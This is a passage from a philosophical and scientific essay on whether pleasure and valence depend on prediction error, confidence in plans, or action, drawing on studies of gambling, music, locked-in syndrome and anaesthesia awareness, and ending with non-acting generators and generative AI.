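This duration is a problem for any theory that identifies valence only with a momentary change. A minute after reading a grade, a student has nothing more to learn about it, so the error has been resolved, but the feeling continues into the evening. Hesp and colleagues could explain this with the slower, second level of their model, and Joffily and Coricelli could treat it as mood. Or the student may keep thinking of new questions the grade raises, such as whether medical school is still possible, and each one could bring a new error.

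The students weren't choosing anything when they opened their results. But their grades reflected how they had studied, so a good grade could also make them more confident in their study habits. The finding therefore fits both a theory about outcomes and a theory about plans.

### Does valence track value or changes in value?

Experiments so far suggest that feelings depend on surprise about rewards. Two more recent lines of work disagree about whether this holds in general.

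Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, reports studies of classical conditioning, in which people learn that one thing signals another but can't influence either. Such studies help separate two ideas that usually make similar predictions. If valence tracks value, a signal that reliably precedes something nice should keep feeling good, but if valence tracks changes in value, the signal should feel good mainly while the person is learning what it means. *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning* found consistent support for the first idea in three studies.

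Parr's participants apparently still felt good about something valuable after its value had stopped changing. This counts against theories that define valence as a rate or an update, which don't easily explain steady contentment.

People with more optimistic expectations also responded more positively to outcomes. Under Pattisapu and colleagues' formula, however, higher expectations should make the same outcome feel worse. Consistent with this, Rutledge and colleagues found that the same payoff brought more happiness when it came from a worse gamble. The two results might be compatible if a hopeful mood makes an outcome feel better while a specific forecast sets the standard it is judged against, but this needs testing.

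*Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reaches the opposite conclusion. In an earlier study, people making visual judgements felt better when they expected easy trials and when trials were easy, but not when trials were easier than expected. The new study changed the task and counted prediction errors over whole blocks of trials as well as single ones. Prediction errors then affected feelings, while expectations and outcomes had a negligible effect. The choice of timescale can therefore determine whether an experiment seems to support a theory that ties feelings to change, which is a reason to be cautious about both conclusions.

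When people do choose, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, a combination of three quantities best explained participants' feelings: the reward, the prediction error, and a comparison with what might have happened instead. Participants also preferred options that had led to better feelings, even after accounting for their preference for larger rewards.

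The third quantity is relevant to theories about plans because a person who regrets picking the left-hand box must have some idea of what the right-hand box would have brought, which usually requires an action model. But affective charge compares how good a person's plans look before and after some evidence, whereas regret compares one outcome with another. The finding therefore shows that alternatives can affect feelings, but not that confidence is the reason.

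These studies explain little about why someone is content on an ordinary day. In the gambling model, w<sub>0</sub> represents a person's baseline happiness, and nothing that happens in the game explains it. Blain and Rutledge rescaled each person's ratings around that person's own average before fitting most of their models. Both teams therefore explain changes in happiness over a few minutes, and a theory could explain those changes perfectly while being wrong about where the baseline comes from.

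### Pleasure in listening

Music allows a test closer to prediction error in the perceptual sense, because a chord can surprise listeners without earning them money. Vincent Cheung and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to estimate how uncertain a listener would be before hearing each of about 80,000 chords from American pop songs, and how surprising the chord would then be. Volunteers rated how much they enjoyed what they heard.

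People enjoyed a surprising chord when they had been fairly sure what was coming, and an unsurprising chord when they had been unsure. Van de Cruys would expect the second result. If an uncertain listener expects a surprise of 3 on average and the chord brings a surprise of 1, the listener has predicted better than expected. The first result seems to be the opposite of what Van de Cruys would expect, because a confident listener who expects a surprise of 0.5 and gets 4 has predicted much worse than expected but enjoys the chord.

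Van de Cruys could say that the pleasure comes just after the surprise, when the listener understands how the odd chord fits, as with a joke. Testing this would require ratings fine enough to separate the surprise from its resolution, and an independent measure of how fast the listener's prediction errors fell. Without these, the finding supports the broad idea that pleasure depends on prediction more than it supports any one equation.

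Also in 2019, Benjamin Gold and colleagues found that people liked music of intermediate predictability best, and preferred more predictable music when it was harder to know what to expect. This resembles Schmidhuber's claim that people are bored by what they already know and by what they can't learn. People may prefer intermediate predictability because they learn fastest from it, but a simple taste for moderate complexity would produce the same preference.

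These listeners didn't choose the chords and couldn't affect them, so their pleasure didn't depend on controlling the sound. They could still move their attention from the tune to the bass, however.

Some newer work uses free energy as a measure of pleasure without checking it against people's feelings. In *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements*, Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa (2026) analysed 1,059 food adverts, each 15 seconds long. They calculated how far each scene should change a viewer's beliefs and used the result as an index of "pleasantness", which tended to be high when the brand appeared. They collected no ratings from viewers and leave that for future work, so we can't tell from their results whether the index matches how pleasant viewers find the scenes.

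### Confidence, wanting and liking

The best-known evidence for confidence in plans comes from a 2015 brain-imaging study by Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues. Participants had to decide how long to wait for a high offer before accepting a low one, and could lose everything if they waited too long. An active inference model predicted their choices better than models that simply maximise reward. Activity in the midbrain, where many dopamine neurons are, followed the model's changing estimate of precision, or confidence in plans.

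Affective charge updates this same kind of precision. But Schwartenbeck and colleagues studied choices and brain activity, not feelings. News that makes a plan look more reliable usually also raises the expected reward, so a theory based on reward prediction errors would predict a similar response from dopamine neurons.

The link with dopamine also creates a difficulty, because the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that dopamine drives wanting, the pull towards a reward, more than liking, the pleasure of getting it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and can starve beside it, but they still lick their lips as much as normal rats do when someone puts sugar water in their mouths. People with addictions can likewise crave a drug intensely while enjoying it less and less.

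If dopamine represents confidence in plans, and liking survives without dopamine, then affective charge may explain wanting rather than liking. The simplest reply is that licking, the evidence for liking in rats, is a reflex and may not reveal what they feel. Another is that the midbrain dopamine signal is only part of how the brain represents confidence, so the feeling could survive without it.

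An experiment on people gives this side some support. According to Blain and Rutledge, a drug that raised dopamine levels made people about as happy with small rewards as with large ones. This is hard to explain if dopamine affects only wanting, unless the drug made people more excited about the next gamble and they reported that excitement as happiness. They were choosing between risky options throughout, so excitement and happiness are difficult to separate.

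The rate theories have a different problem with Berridge's distinction, because they have to explain with one quantity, the change in error, how craving can grow while enjoyment shrinks. Fernandez Velasco and Loev could treat craving as a forecast that stays high even though it keeps turning out wrong. But they identify a high forecast with pleasure, so craving should feel good, and many people who crave a drug would say it doesn't.

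### A pain that everyone expects

An injection still hurts when the patient knows exactly when it will come and how it will feel. Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues use this case in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* to object to Joffily and Coricelli's theory. If the patient has predicted the needle well, free energy should be steady or falling, so on that theory the patient should feel neutral or even good.

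Joffily and Coricelli could reply that the injection violates a higher-level expectation, as in their example of the pedestrian and the bicycle. Ransom and colleagues accept this explanation for the bicycle but doubt that it works for the injection, because people who go to the doctor for an injection generally expect to get one. The theory would need an even more general expectation of never being injured, which Ransom and colleagues call somewhat ad hoc.

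A supporter of active inference could say that evolution gave animals such an expectation and that experience cannot revise it. Solms and Friston already treat the body's limits this way. The reply explains why free energy rises when the needle goes in, but not why a constant ache keeps hurting.

The problem is worse for Pattisapu and colleagues' formula. If the patient is certain of the pain, its utility equals the expected utility, so valence is exactly zero. Pattisapu and colleagues could say that the bad feeling came earlier, when the patient learned about the injection. This may describe dread, but it implies that a patient who had come to terms with the injection would feel nothing bad when the needle went in.

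Small losses of money provide a mild comparison. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) sometimes made people choose between a certain loss of 10 to 30 cents and a gamble that could lose them more. In their model of happiness, the weight for certain sums was positive, which implies that a certain loss makes people less happy even though its reward prediction error is zero. However, that weight combined gains and losses, and the two unattractive options may themselves have been worse than people expected.

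Balduzzi's account avoids the problem, because in it a pain signal affects valence whether or not the person saw it coming.

Ransom and colleagues add that people usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Joffily and Coricelli's slope doesn't produce this difference, because equal rises and falls in free energy give equal and opposite valences. Blain and Rutledge found that losing a race affected happiness more than winning one. But participants won 81% of races in the stable task, so losses were much more surprising than wins, and prediction error could explain at least part of the difference. Separating the effect of loss from the effect of surprise would require losses that are no more surprising than gains.

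### Attention to a dog that is rarely there

Ransom and colleagues' main argument concerns attention. They imagine someone who walks past the same house every day. One morning, a Doberman rushes at the fence. From then on the walker always looks at the fence, although the dog is rarely in the yard.

In predictive processing, attention means giving more weight to signals the brain expects to be precise. The fence is a poor source of such signals because there is almost never anything of interest there. Ransom and colleagues say the walker looks because a mistake would have serious consequences. They make the same point with a button that pays $1,000 one time in a hundred. A person would watch it closely even though the reward is unreliable, because the expected payoff is $10 per press.

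Ransom and colleagues then consider whether theories of feeling can supply what is missing. Miller and Clark propose that regions beneath the cortex adjust precision according to what matters to the body. Ransom and colleagues answer that these regions may well strengthen important signals, but that importance is different from reliability. On Seth's account, the walker may predict a racing heart at the sight of the dog. But the dog probably won't appear, so the walker shouldn't predict much bodily change.

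Joffily and Coricelli could say that the walker is anxious, and that anxiety increases attention by making new errors count for more. This requires free energy to rise at some level when the walker sees the fence. But if the fence makes the walker's heart beat faster every morning, the walker will soon predict this too. The account also seems to imply that people pay less attention when things are going well, yet a person who might win $1,000 is likely to be both pleased and alert.

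Ransom and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a separate measure of value, such as a utility function. Active inference may already have one, because in van Oostrum and colleagues' version an agent's preferences are separate from its predictions. Suppose the walker predicts a 1% chance that the dog will appear, but the walker's preferences give that outcome a probability of only 0.01%. The risk term is 0.036, but it would be zero if the preferences matched the prediction. Looking at the fence could then be worthwhile because it helps the walker avoid an unlikely and unwanted outcome.

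Ransom and colleagues, who object to the claim that minimising prediction error explains everything, would probably reply to this answer that such preferences are a utility function under another name. Friston and colleagues' alternative, in which to prefer something is to expect it, keeps the theory unified but brings back the problem of the dog. For valence, the argument suggests that a system that only predicts may lack something that makes one outcome matter more than another. It doesn't suggest that action is what's missing, since a system could value outcomes it can't change.

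### Who made the choice?

None of these studies varies whether people choose while keeping their prediction errors the same, so none can show whether feeling good requires choosing. Rutledge and colleagues let everyone choose, as did Blain and Rutledge. Music listeners and people in conditioning studies didn't choose, but they also experienced different things from the gamblers, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of choice.

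Gädeke and colleagues come closest. In two studies, with 40 and 44 people, each participant played a friendly drawing game with a partner, then faced a series of choices between a guaranteed sum and a lottery. On some trials the participant chose for themselves, on some they chose for both people, and on others the partner appeared to choose for both, though an algorithm actually made the choice.

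Participants' happiness rose and fell with outcomes they hadn't chosen. Overall, they were slightly less happy when they chose, by 0.14 standard deviations in the first study and 0.24 in the second. Gädeke and colleagues suggest that responsibility may burden people. Participants felt worse about a partner's bad result if they had picked the lottery themselves, but who had chosen made no difference when the partner did well.

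If choosing were pleasurable in itself, one might have expected the opposite. But the two kinds of trial differed in more than who chose. The algorithm always took the option with the higher average payoff, and people didn't always do so, which led to different lotteries and different expectations. On about two-thirds of trials, the choice also affected the partner's money, which raised the question of who was to blame for a bad result.

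Gädeke and colleagues' models also use the same weight for a participant's own prediction errors regardless of who made the choice, so the models can't show whether people enjoy a win more when it follows their own choice.

A better experiment would pair each chooser with a watcher. The watcher would see the same options, know the same odds and receive the same payoffs, but would not make the choice. Before each outcome, both would state what they expected, so the experimenter could check whether their prediction errors matched. If watchers reported as much pleasure as choosers, the result would count against theories in which pleasure depends on making a choice.

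It would be weaker evidence against affective charge, because someone who can only watch for an afternoon still has their action model and can think about what they would have picked.

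## What counts as acting, and as modelling one's own actions?

People with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, are conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, and some live this way for years. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to communicate in code. If feeling good depended on moving around in the world, they would feel very little that is good.

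### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 rated themselves at 0 or above (median +3) and 18 below 0 (median −4).

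The sample has obvious biases. Only 91 people (54%) replied, and the 26 of them who left out key questions had more pain than the other respondents. The patients also needed helpers to fill in the form, and may not have wanted to tell a carer that they were miserable. But even if all 103 people who didn't reply or left out key questions were unhappy, 47 out of 168 (28%) would still have rated themselves at 0 or above. A few sincere reports are enough to refute the claim that nobody can feel good without moving around.

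A bigger limitation is that 70% of the 65 people had regained some movement in a limb, and 55% had regained some speech. People with total locked-in syndrome, who can't even move their eyes, couldn't have answered.

People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. Following the same patients over time helps distinguish these explanations, and Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) did this in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises their results for 39 people surveyed in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life, and their level of disability in 2007 did not correlate with their quality of life in 2013. Carers and relatives tend to expect a worse quality of life than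 patients report, according to a review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*.

### Awake under a paralysing drug

During surgery, anaesthetists often give a drug that stops nerves from activating the muscles. Occasionally the anaesthetic is too weak, and the patient wakes up but can't show it. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) reports a British national audit in which patients became aware in about 1 in 8,000 operations with a paralysing drug and 1 in 136,000 without one. Only patients who had received the drug suffered psychological trauma. They found the paralysis more distressing than any pain, and some felt entombed.

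Paralysed people can also think and follow instructions. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, analysed old recordings of six healthy volunteers who had taken a paralysing drug while fully awake. A tight cuff kept the drug out of one forearm, so for up to 18 minutes they could signal with that hand while doing mental tasks. Most of the brainwave measures used to detect awareness classified the volunteers as unaware. One popular measure of signal complexity failed to detect awareness in any of the recordings made under paralysis. In ordinary waking people, it apparently picks up muscle activity as well as brain activity.

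These cases rule out the idea that feeling requires bodily movement, but not the idea that it requires action in some wider sense. The drug affects the muscles that move the skeleton, so the brain can still adjust the heart and blood vessels, which Seth and Friston count as action. Locked-in and paralysed people also pay attention, imagine things and make plans.

Pandit traces the distress of paralysis to failed attempts to act. When lower parts of the brain send an instruction to the muscles, they also send a copy to the cortex, which compares it with the sensations that come back. If a paralysed patient tries to move, the expected sensations don't arrive, so the cortex sends stronger commands, which also fail. An epidural blocks sensations as well as commands, so the cortex has nothing to compare and patients stay comfortable. In 1979 an anaesthetist described a patient who was largely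 awake during an operation and communicated throughout with one unparalysed hand. Pandit presumes that being able to move, along with constant reassurance, protected her from trauma.

Pandit admits that someone could call this a theory of convenience, because it doesn't lead to a testable prediction. Volunteers and patients with partial paralysis also usually knew what to expect, which might explain their calm without any theory about motor commands.

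The theory of affective charge can describe the patient's panic. The patient expects to move, but the evidence strongly favours lying still, which is the worse policy, so the charge is negative, as it was when the walker took a wrong turn. Someone who already knows they can't move has little belief left to shift, so the charge should shrink over time. This fits the better ratings from people who have been locked in for longer, though it doesn't explain why so many of those ratings are well above zero. The rate theories can explain the panic too, because a failed movement produces a sudden rise in prediction error.

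### Brains without inputs or outputs

A better test would be a brain that can't affect anything outside itself. Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, discuss what Bayne and colleagues call an "island of awareness". This would be a conscious system that receives nothing from the body or the outside world and can't express anything through movement. Dreaming and locked-in syndrome come close, but in both the brain keeps some connection to the body or the outside world.

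Possible examples include brain organoids, a brain kept alive outside the skull, and the part of a brain that surgeons disconnect in a hemispherotomy. Researchers have recorded spontaneous activity between neurons in pig brains removed after death. Nobody knows whether any of these systems has experiences.

If a disconnected brain did feel pleasure, then pleasure wouldn't require any effect on the outside world. But such a brain could still direct its own attention, so a theory that counts this as action could still hold that pleasure requires action.

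### Actions inside the head

Hesp and colleagues need mental policies to explain why a joke or a solved puzzle feels good to someone sitting still. When someone notices a pattern that favours the better of two approaches to a puzzle, they get a positive charge, as the walker did on seeing trees.

*The Problem of Mental Action* describes mental action as control over how strongly one part of the brain influences another, without using the senses or the rest of the body. In a commentary of the same name, Pezzulo (2018) notes that mental actions don't directly change the external environment.

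Attention is the example of mental action that researchers have modelled in most detail. In *Towards a Computational Phenomenology of Mental Action*, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2021) built a simulated agent with three levels. At the lowest level, the agent perceives a stimulus. The second level represents whether the agent is focused or distracted, which sets the precision of perception. At this level, the agent also chooses between policies that keep its attention where it is and policies that move it. The third level represents how aware the agent is of where its attention is. Fernández Velasco and Loev report that the agent cycles between mind-wandering and renewed focus, as people do when they meditate.

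The lizard illustrates what such a policy does. In these models, precision is an exponent on the likelihood, so paying attention makes the evidence count for more. The lizard starts with a belief of 0.80 that it is in a warm place, and then its skin feels cold.

| Lizard's attention to its skin | Precision | Probability of cold skin in a warm place | Belief in "warm place" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
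| Distracted | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Focused | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The input is the same in every row, and the lizard doesn't move. If it can predict these results and choose among the three settings, it has an action model for its own attention.

This works well for puzzles, since people often try one approach after another. Jokes are harder, because listeners don't seem to choose to understand a punchline. In Fernández Velasco and Loev's model of insight, a new idea appears when the brain simplifies its model of a problem. Only after the insight does the feeling of "aha" capture attention and let the person act quickly. Hesp and colleagues could reply that understanding the joke makes the listener more confident in some way of thinking, but they would have to show which alternatives the listener was comparing.

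### Is everything a mental action?

If mental actions count, it's hard to find anything a conscious brain does without acting. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, define active inference to include almost any policy-guided control of precision, anywhere in the brain. They say it may be impossible to stop all of it without making the person unconscious. If so, experimenters couldn't test whether feeling requires action by stopping all action in a conscious person and checking whether feeling remains.

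The definition does exclude some brain activity. Robinson and colleagues name interpretation, imagery and generating predictions as activities that need not involve a policy. This is a problem for the explanation of jokes, because getting a joke looks like interpretation.

It also excludes many machines, such as a radio that turns up its own volume when the signal weakens. The radio controls gain, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't compare options. Balduzzi's definition of action is much looser and covers the firing of a single neuron.

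But other ordinary software does compare options for its own processing. When someone searches a large database, the program typically estimates how long several ways of running the search would take and picks the fastest. Some programs switch to another plan midway if the early results differ enough from the estimates. If the program also kept a probability for each plan and used expected running time as its G, it could have a positive affective charge.

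Counting mental actions therefore weakens the claim that feeling requires action, though not so much that every processor qualifies. The claim originally seemed to be that feeling belongs to creatures that do things in the world, but now it requires only that a system choose between ways of processing information, which a database can do. Supporters of affective charge can still say that the database feels nothing because it isn't conscious, but then mental action doesn't explain the difference between the database and a person.

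Robinson and colleagues plan to test the more modest prediction that reducing active inference delays new experiences. Their experiments use an illusion in which a pattern moving around a still target near the edge of vision makes the target disappear from awareness. In the active condition, participants report that the target has vanished, move their eyes to where it was, and press a button when they see it again. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the experimenters move the whole display, replaying the participants' earlier eye movements so that the same images fall on the retina.

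If active inference matters as they propose, the target should return to awareness sooner in the active condition. They say that no difference, or a later return, would be strong evidence against their hypothesis. They were still collecting data when they published the plan in December 2025.

The design is useful because it varies action while keeping the visual input the same, which no existing study of happiness does. But passive participants still choose to hold their gaze and can direct their attention. Even a positive result would show only that acting speeds up a change in experience, and the experiments don't measure whether anything feels good.

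### Reacting and comparing futures

Another approach is to ask what kind of action matters. In *The Markov Blankets of Life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) distinguish mere active inference from adaptive active inference. Their example of the first is two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Each clock's swing slightly shakes the beam and so affects the other clock, until the two swing in step. One could describe each clock as inferring what the other is doing and acting on it, but the clocks only react to each other, and neither considers a different way to swing.

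In adaptive active inference, a system has a model that extends into the future, and it chooses between actions by comparing their expected free energy. A lizard choosing whether to crawl into the sun does this, but a thermostat doesn't.

Kirchhoff and colleagues use the distinction to explain what makes living things autonomous, not to explain feeling. Nave, Deane, Miller and Clark (2022) connect it to experience in *Expecting some action*. They note that a very wide range of systems make predictions, and ask which of these can sensibly be called conscious. They suggest that the answer involves expected free energy and the range of possible actions whose results a system can assess.

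Ordinary vision makes this plausible. Someone looking at a mug from the front sees a solid object, and seeing it as solid may partly mean expecting to see its other side if they walked around it. This expectation is about an action they may never take, so a paralysed person could have it too.

However, a system could have a similar expectation without connecting it to anything it might do. A train passenger expects a church to look different from further down the line, but the driver controls the movement. A model with only the rule p(s′ | s) can predict how the church's appearance will change. Nave and colleagues therefore need to show that experience depends on expectations about one's own possible actions, rather than on expectations about changing viewpoints in general. If they could, the result would also apply to pleasure, because a system with no experiences can't have pleasant ones.

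### A fish that doesn't know it is swimming

Friston and colleagues draw a different line with their strange particles, whose actions don't directly influence their internal states. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, write this in a form that makes the difference from an ordinary particle easy to see. Leaving out random noise, the internal states μ change as follows:

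Ordinary: dμ/dt = f(s, a, μ)

Strange: dμ/dt = f(s, μ)

Here s stands for the sensory states and a for the active states. The strange particle's equation does not include a, so the particle has to infer its actions, along with everything else outside its internal states, from what it senses.

A strange particle can infer a movement without inferring that it is the one moving, so this inference need not be self-awareness. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish looking for food. To an observer, the fish seems to be searching, but the fish itself may believe that it is "propelled through water in a fortuitous and benevolent way" that brings food to its mouth.

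According to Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, the fish has beliefs about its movements and about the water, but none about its own internal states, so it can't connect the two. They propose adding a second level whose states represent the first level's internal states. If this second level can also change the first level's beliefs, for example by raising their precision, the system is capable of mental action.

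A system with both levels can believe that its movements depend on what is happening inside it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa identify this belief with a sense of agency. They measure its strength by the mutual information between internal states and actions, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

| How often the person believes that movement matches intention | Strength of the sense of agency |
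|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

They suggest testing the measure with a task in which several squares move on a screen and people work out which one they control. The measure should correlate with how people behave as they find out.

By the same measure, a fully paralysed person who has realised that nothing moves when they try should have no sense of agency over their limbs. Their distress shows that feeling can persist without that sense. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa themselves allow that systems with no beliefs about their own internal states might have experiences, but without a sense of being an agent or of being separate from the world. They also conjecture that every system has an innermost level that no other part of it represents. If they are right, a theory that required a system to represent everything it does would exclude all systems, including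 people.

These conditions are easy to confuse because they often occur together in people:

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mere active inference | States that influence the outside world and respond to it | A pendulum clock on a shared beam |
| Adaptive active inference | Comparing the expected results of different actions | A lizard deciding whether to crawl into the sun |
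| Being a strange particle | Actions that affect internal states only indirectly | A fish that takes its swimming for a helpful current |
| Mental action | Higher-level states that change lower-level beliefs | Someone bringing their attention back to a lecture |
| Sense of agency | Beliefs that link one's internal states to one's actions | Someone who finds the square they control |

Affective charge requires beliefs about policies and a score for each policy. This requirement is closest to adaptive active inference. It doesn't require a sense of agency, because the fish could become more confident that it was following a good path while attributing its progress entirely to the current.

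### Does the model belong to the system or the scientist?

All of these conditions assume that a system has a definite boundary and a definite model. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) question this assumption in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Markov blankets were originally a feature of statistical models. They say that writers on active inference often treat the blankets as physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings, and that the statistics alone can't justify this.

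For example, a scientist might describe how the sun affects a lizard with this chain:

sun → skin temperature → heat receptors → nerve → brain

Once someone knows the temperature of the lizard's skin, knowing about the sun doesn't improve their prediction of its brain activity. The same is true if they know the state of the heat receptors or the nerve instead. Any of the three can serve as the Markov blanket, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is the lizard's boundary.

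Bruineberg and colleagues similarly distinguish a scientist using a model to make inferences about an organism from an organism using a model to make inferences about the world. For example, a meteorologist can have a model of a storm even though the storm has no model of anything.

Whether a person can be a strange particle depends on which parts of the body a scientist counts as active states. In Pandit's account, the cortex gets a copy of each instruction that lower parts of the brain send to the muscles. If the scientist counts those lower parts as active states, the copy is a direct influence of action on internal states, so the person is an ordinary particle. If only the muscles count as active states, the copy passes between internal states, and the same person can be a strange particle.

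The scale of the description also matters, because strange particles must have almost no random noise in their own states. Friston and colleagues meet this requirement by describing large things coarsely enough for the noise to average out. They also note that a scientist may be able to make a noisy particle noise-free by treating the noise in its senses as part of the outside world.

One reply from supporters of the framework is to accept that the language of inference is only a way of describing systems. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) says that if a system has the right kind of boundary, its inside and outside will "look as if" they are tracking each other. Scientists can use this to predict behaviour, but it's an awkward basis for a theory of pleasure, because a system that only looks as if it is becoming more confident might not actually feel good.

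Sandved-Smith and Da Costa suggest a test that depends less on the observer. They say researchers could in principle record how the parts of a system change over time, work out which parts influence which, and check whether the result has the structure they describe. Researchers have already tried methods for finding nested boundaries in brain-imaging data. Which parts influence which is a fact about the system, even if scientists disagree about what to call the parts. But someone still has to choose which variables to record and how finely, and the lizard's chain shows that several boundaries can fit the same facts.

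In a third reply, Wiese and Friston argue that, under the free energy principle, describing a system's computations is equivalent to describing a physical system that interacts with its environment. This lets them distinguish a conscious system from a computer that merely simulates one. They also treat computations as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so they don't have to say that a system feels something just because it can be loosely described as performing the right computations. Scientists still need a way to decide which computations a system performs.

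### If nothing settles the question

If there is no fact about whether some systems model their own actions, we can't use affective charge to determine whether those systems feel good. One scientist could describe such a system as having two policies and calculate a positive charge, while another could describe it as having none and get zero. But whether a toothache hurts doesn't seem to depend on how someone else describes the person who has it.

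A defender could accept that feeling has borderline cases, as being alive arguably does. A person who can explain what they would do if the train were late clearly has an action model, and a storm clearly doesn't, so the borderline cases would fall between them, among systems such as simple animals and unusual machines. But it's hard to imagine what it would be like to have an experience when no fact settles whether it is pleasant or neutral.

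The rate theories have the same problem, because free energy also depends on a model. The lizard's move from cold to warmth had a valence of +1.05 under a model that gave the warm place a prior probability of 0.8. If a second scientist models the same lizard but gives the warm place a prior of 0.2, F rises instead of falling, and the same move has a valence of −1.05.

The lizard keeps crawling towards the sun, which is good evidence that it expects warmth. An animal that never moved would give observers no such evidence, so they would have to find its model by looking inside it. Action would then help observers discover what a system feels, even if the system could feel it without acting.

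Balduzzi's theory is less affected because it doesn't use a generative model. But it measures how sensitive a system's actions are to its parameters, so someone still has to decide which of the system's states are its actions.

An engineered agent like van Oostrum and colleagues' stores its rule for how states change, p(s′ | s, a), as a table of numbers with a column for each action. Anyone can read the table, but a column stands for crawling only because choosing it makes the agent crawl. If engineers copied the table into a machine that couldn't choose or carry out actions, the same column could equally well stand for a cloud moving away from the sun.

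One answer is that a state's meaning depends on its history. On this view, the column stands for crawling because it comes from a lizard whose ancestors used that part of their brains to control crawling. The copy would then have an action model that an identical machine formed by chance would lack. Someone who thinks feelings depend only on what is happening inside a system now would have to reject this answer, because the two machines are the same inside.

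## What does each theory imply for a generator that never acts?

Engineers who wanted to reproduce the lizard's pleasure on a warm afternoon without a living lizard could build several kinds of machine. The simplest is a fixed pattern, which copies the state of the lizard's brain at its most pleasant moment and never changes. A passive predictor receives inputs and updates its beliefs, and the engineers arrange the inputs so that its prediction error keeps falling. An attention-shifter can also choose which inputs to attend to, but makes no other choices. The most elaborate design simulates the whole lizard, a sun, and a rock it can crawl onto.

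None of these affects anything outside the machine. But the attention-shifter chooses mental actions and the simulated lizard moves around in its simulated world, so only the fixed pattern and the passive predictor are non-acting generators in the strict sense. Few theorists have discussed such machines, so most of the verdicts have to be inferred from the theories' equations. The verdicts also depend on the assumption that the machine has experiences of some kind.

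### A fixed pattern

If valence is the rate at which free energy changes over time, a machine whose free energy stays constant feels neither good nor bad. Joffily and Coricelli distinguish valence from value, which is high when free energy is low. A machine whose free energy stayed low and constant would therefore have high value but neutral valence.

Other theories compare quantities that a machine can hold at the same time, so freezing the machine preserves the comparison. Pattisapu and colleagues' formula compares an outcome with what the agent expected, and it gave the lizard that had stayed put a valence of +1.43 when the sun unexpectedly came out. A copy frozen at that instant would still have the warm skin and the low expectation, so the formula would give +1.43 for as long as the copy had power. Likewise, a frozen machine could store the kind of optimistic forecast that Fernandez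 Velasco and Loev identify with pleasure, without ever receiving evidence that the forecast was wrong. Affective charge also compares two sets of beliefs, but Hesp and colleagues define it as an update, which a frozen machine can't make.

A frozen machine probably doesn't expect anything, though, because a stored number is a forecast only if the system uses it as one, and this machine never uses it. Wiese and Friston argue more generally that, under the free energy principle, the neural correlates of consciousness must be patterns of change in brain activity, not momentary states. If so, a frozen machine has no experiences.

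Solms and colleagues mention a related finding from the early 1950s. When experimenters kept a vertical line perfectly still relative to a person's eye, the line soon faded from awareness. Solms and colleagues take this as a sign that conscious perception, like feeling, depends on uncertainty. But the line may have faded because cells in the eye stopped responding to constant light, in which case the finding is weak evidence about a pattern held deeper in the brain.

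### A predictor that only receives

Joffily and Coricelli's simulated agents at the slot machine were passive predictors, and they write in the paper's summary that their emotional agent can "experience basic forms of emotion". On their definition, a generator that never acts should therefore have positive valence if its inputs are arranged so that its prediction error keeps falling. The same should hold for Van de Cruys if error falls faster than the generator expects, and for Fernandez Velasco and Loev if the generator predicts the fall. Kiverstein and colleagues would disagree, because they place valence in a skilled body with opportunities to act.

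The predictor might not even need inputs to have valence. Wiese and Friston argue that a conscious system cut off from the world would have to minimise the complexity of its internal model, meaning the distance between its beliefs and its priors. After the lizard felt the cold, its model's complexity was 0.57. If its senses then stopped working, its free energy would consist of complexity alone and drop from 0.57 to zero as its belief returned to the prior. By Joffily and Coricelli's definition, this drop would be mildly pleasant.

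A passive predictor has no policies, so its affective charge is zero. *Born to act* obscures this by describing the charge in two ways. It first links positive valence to errors that fall faster and faster, and then links affective charge to confidence in evaluating policies. A passive predictor can meet only the first description, but the formula for affective charge supports the second.

Another active-inference account, *Feeling our place in the world*, ties valence to how accurately a system predicts its own actions, which it treats as a sign that the system can take actions that suit its goals. A generator that never acts could predict that it will do nothing and always be right. On a literal reading, this would give it positive valence, but its accuracy would not be a sign of that ability.

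Active-inference theorists have compared generative AI with living things, but they were mostly asking about understanding. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that an organism's model has to control how its actions change its sensations, whereas generative AI learns its model passively. An organism constantly tests its model by acting on the world, and they consider this testing essential to genuine understanding. For example, someone who has only watched barometers may predict rain well without knowing whether moving the needle would bring rain, which they could soon find out by moving it.

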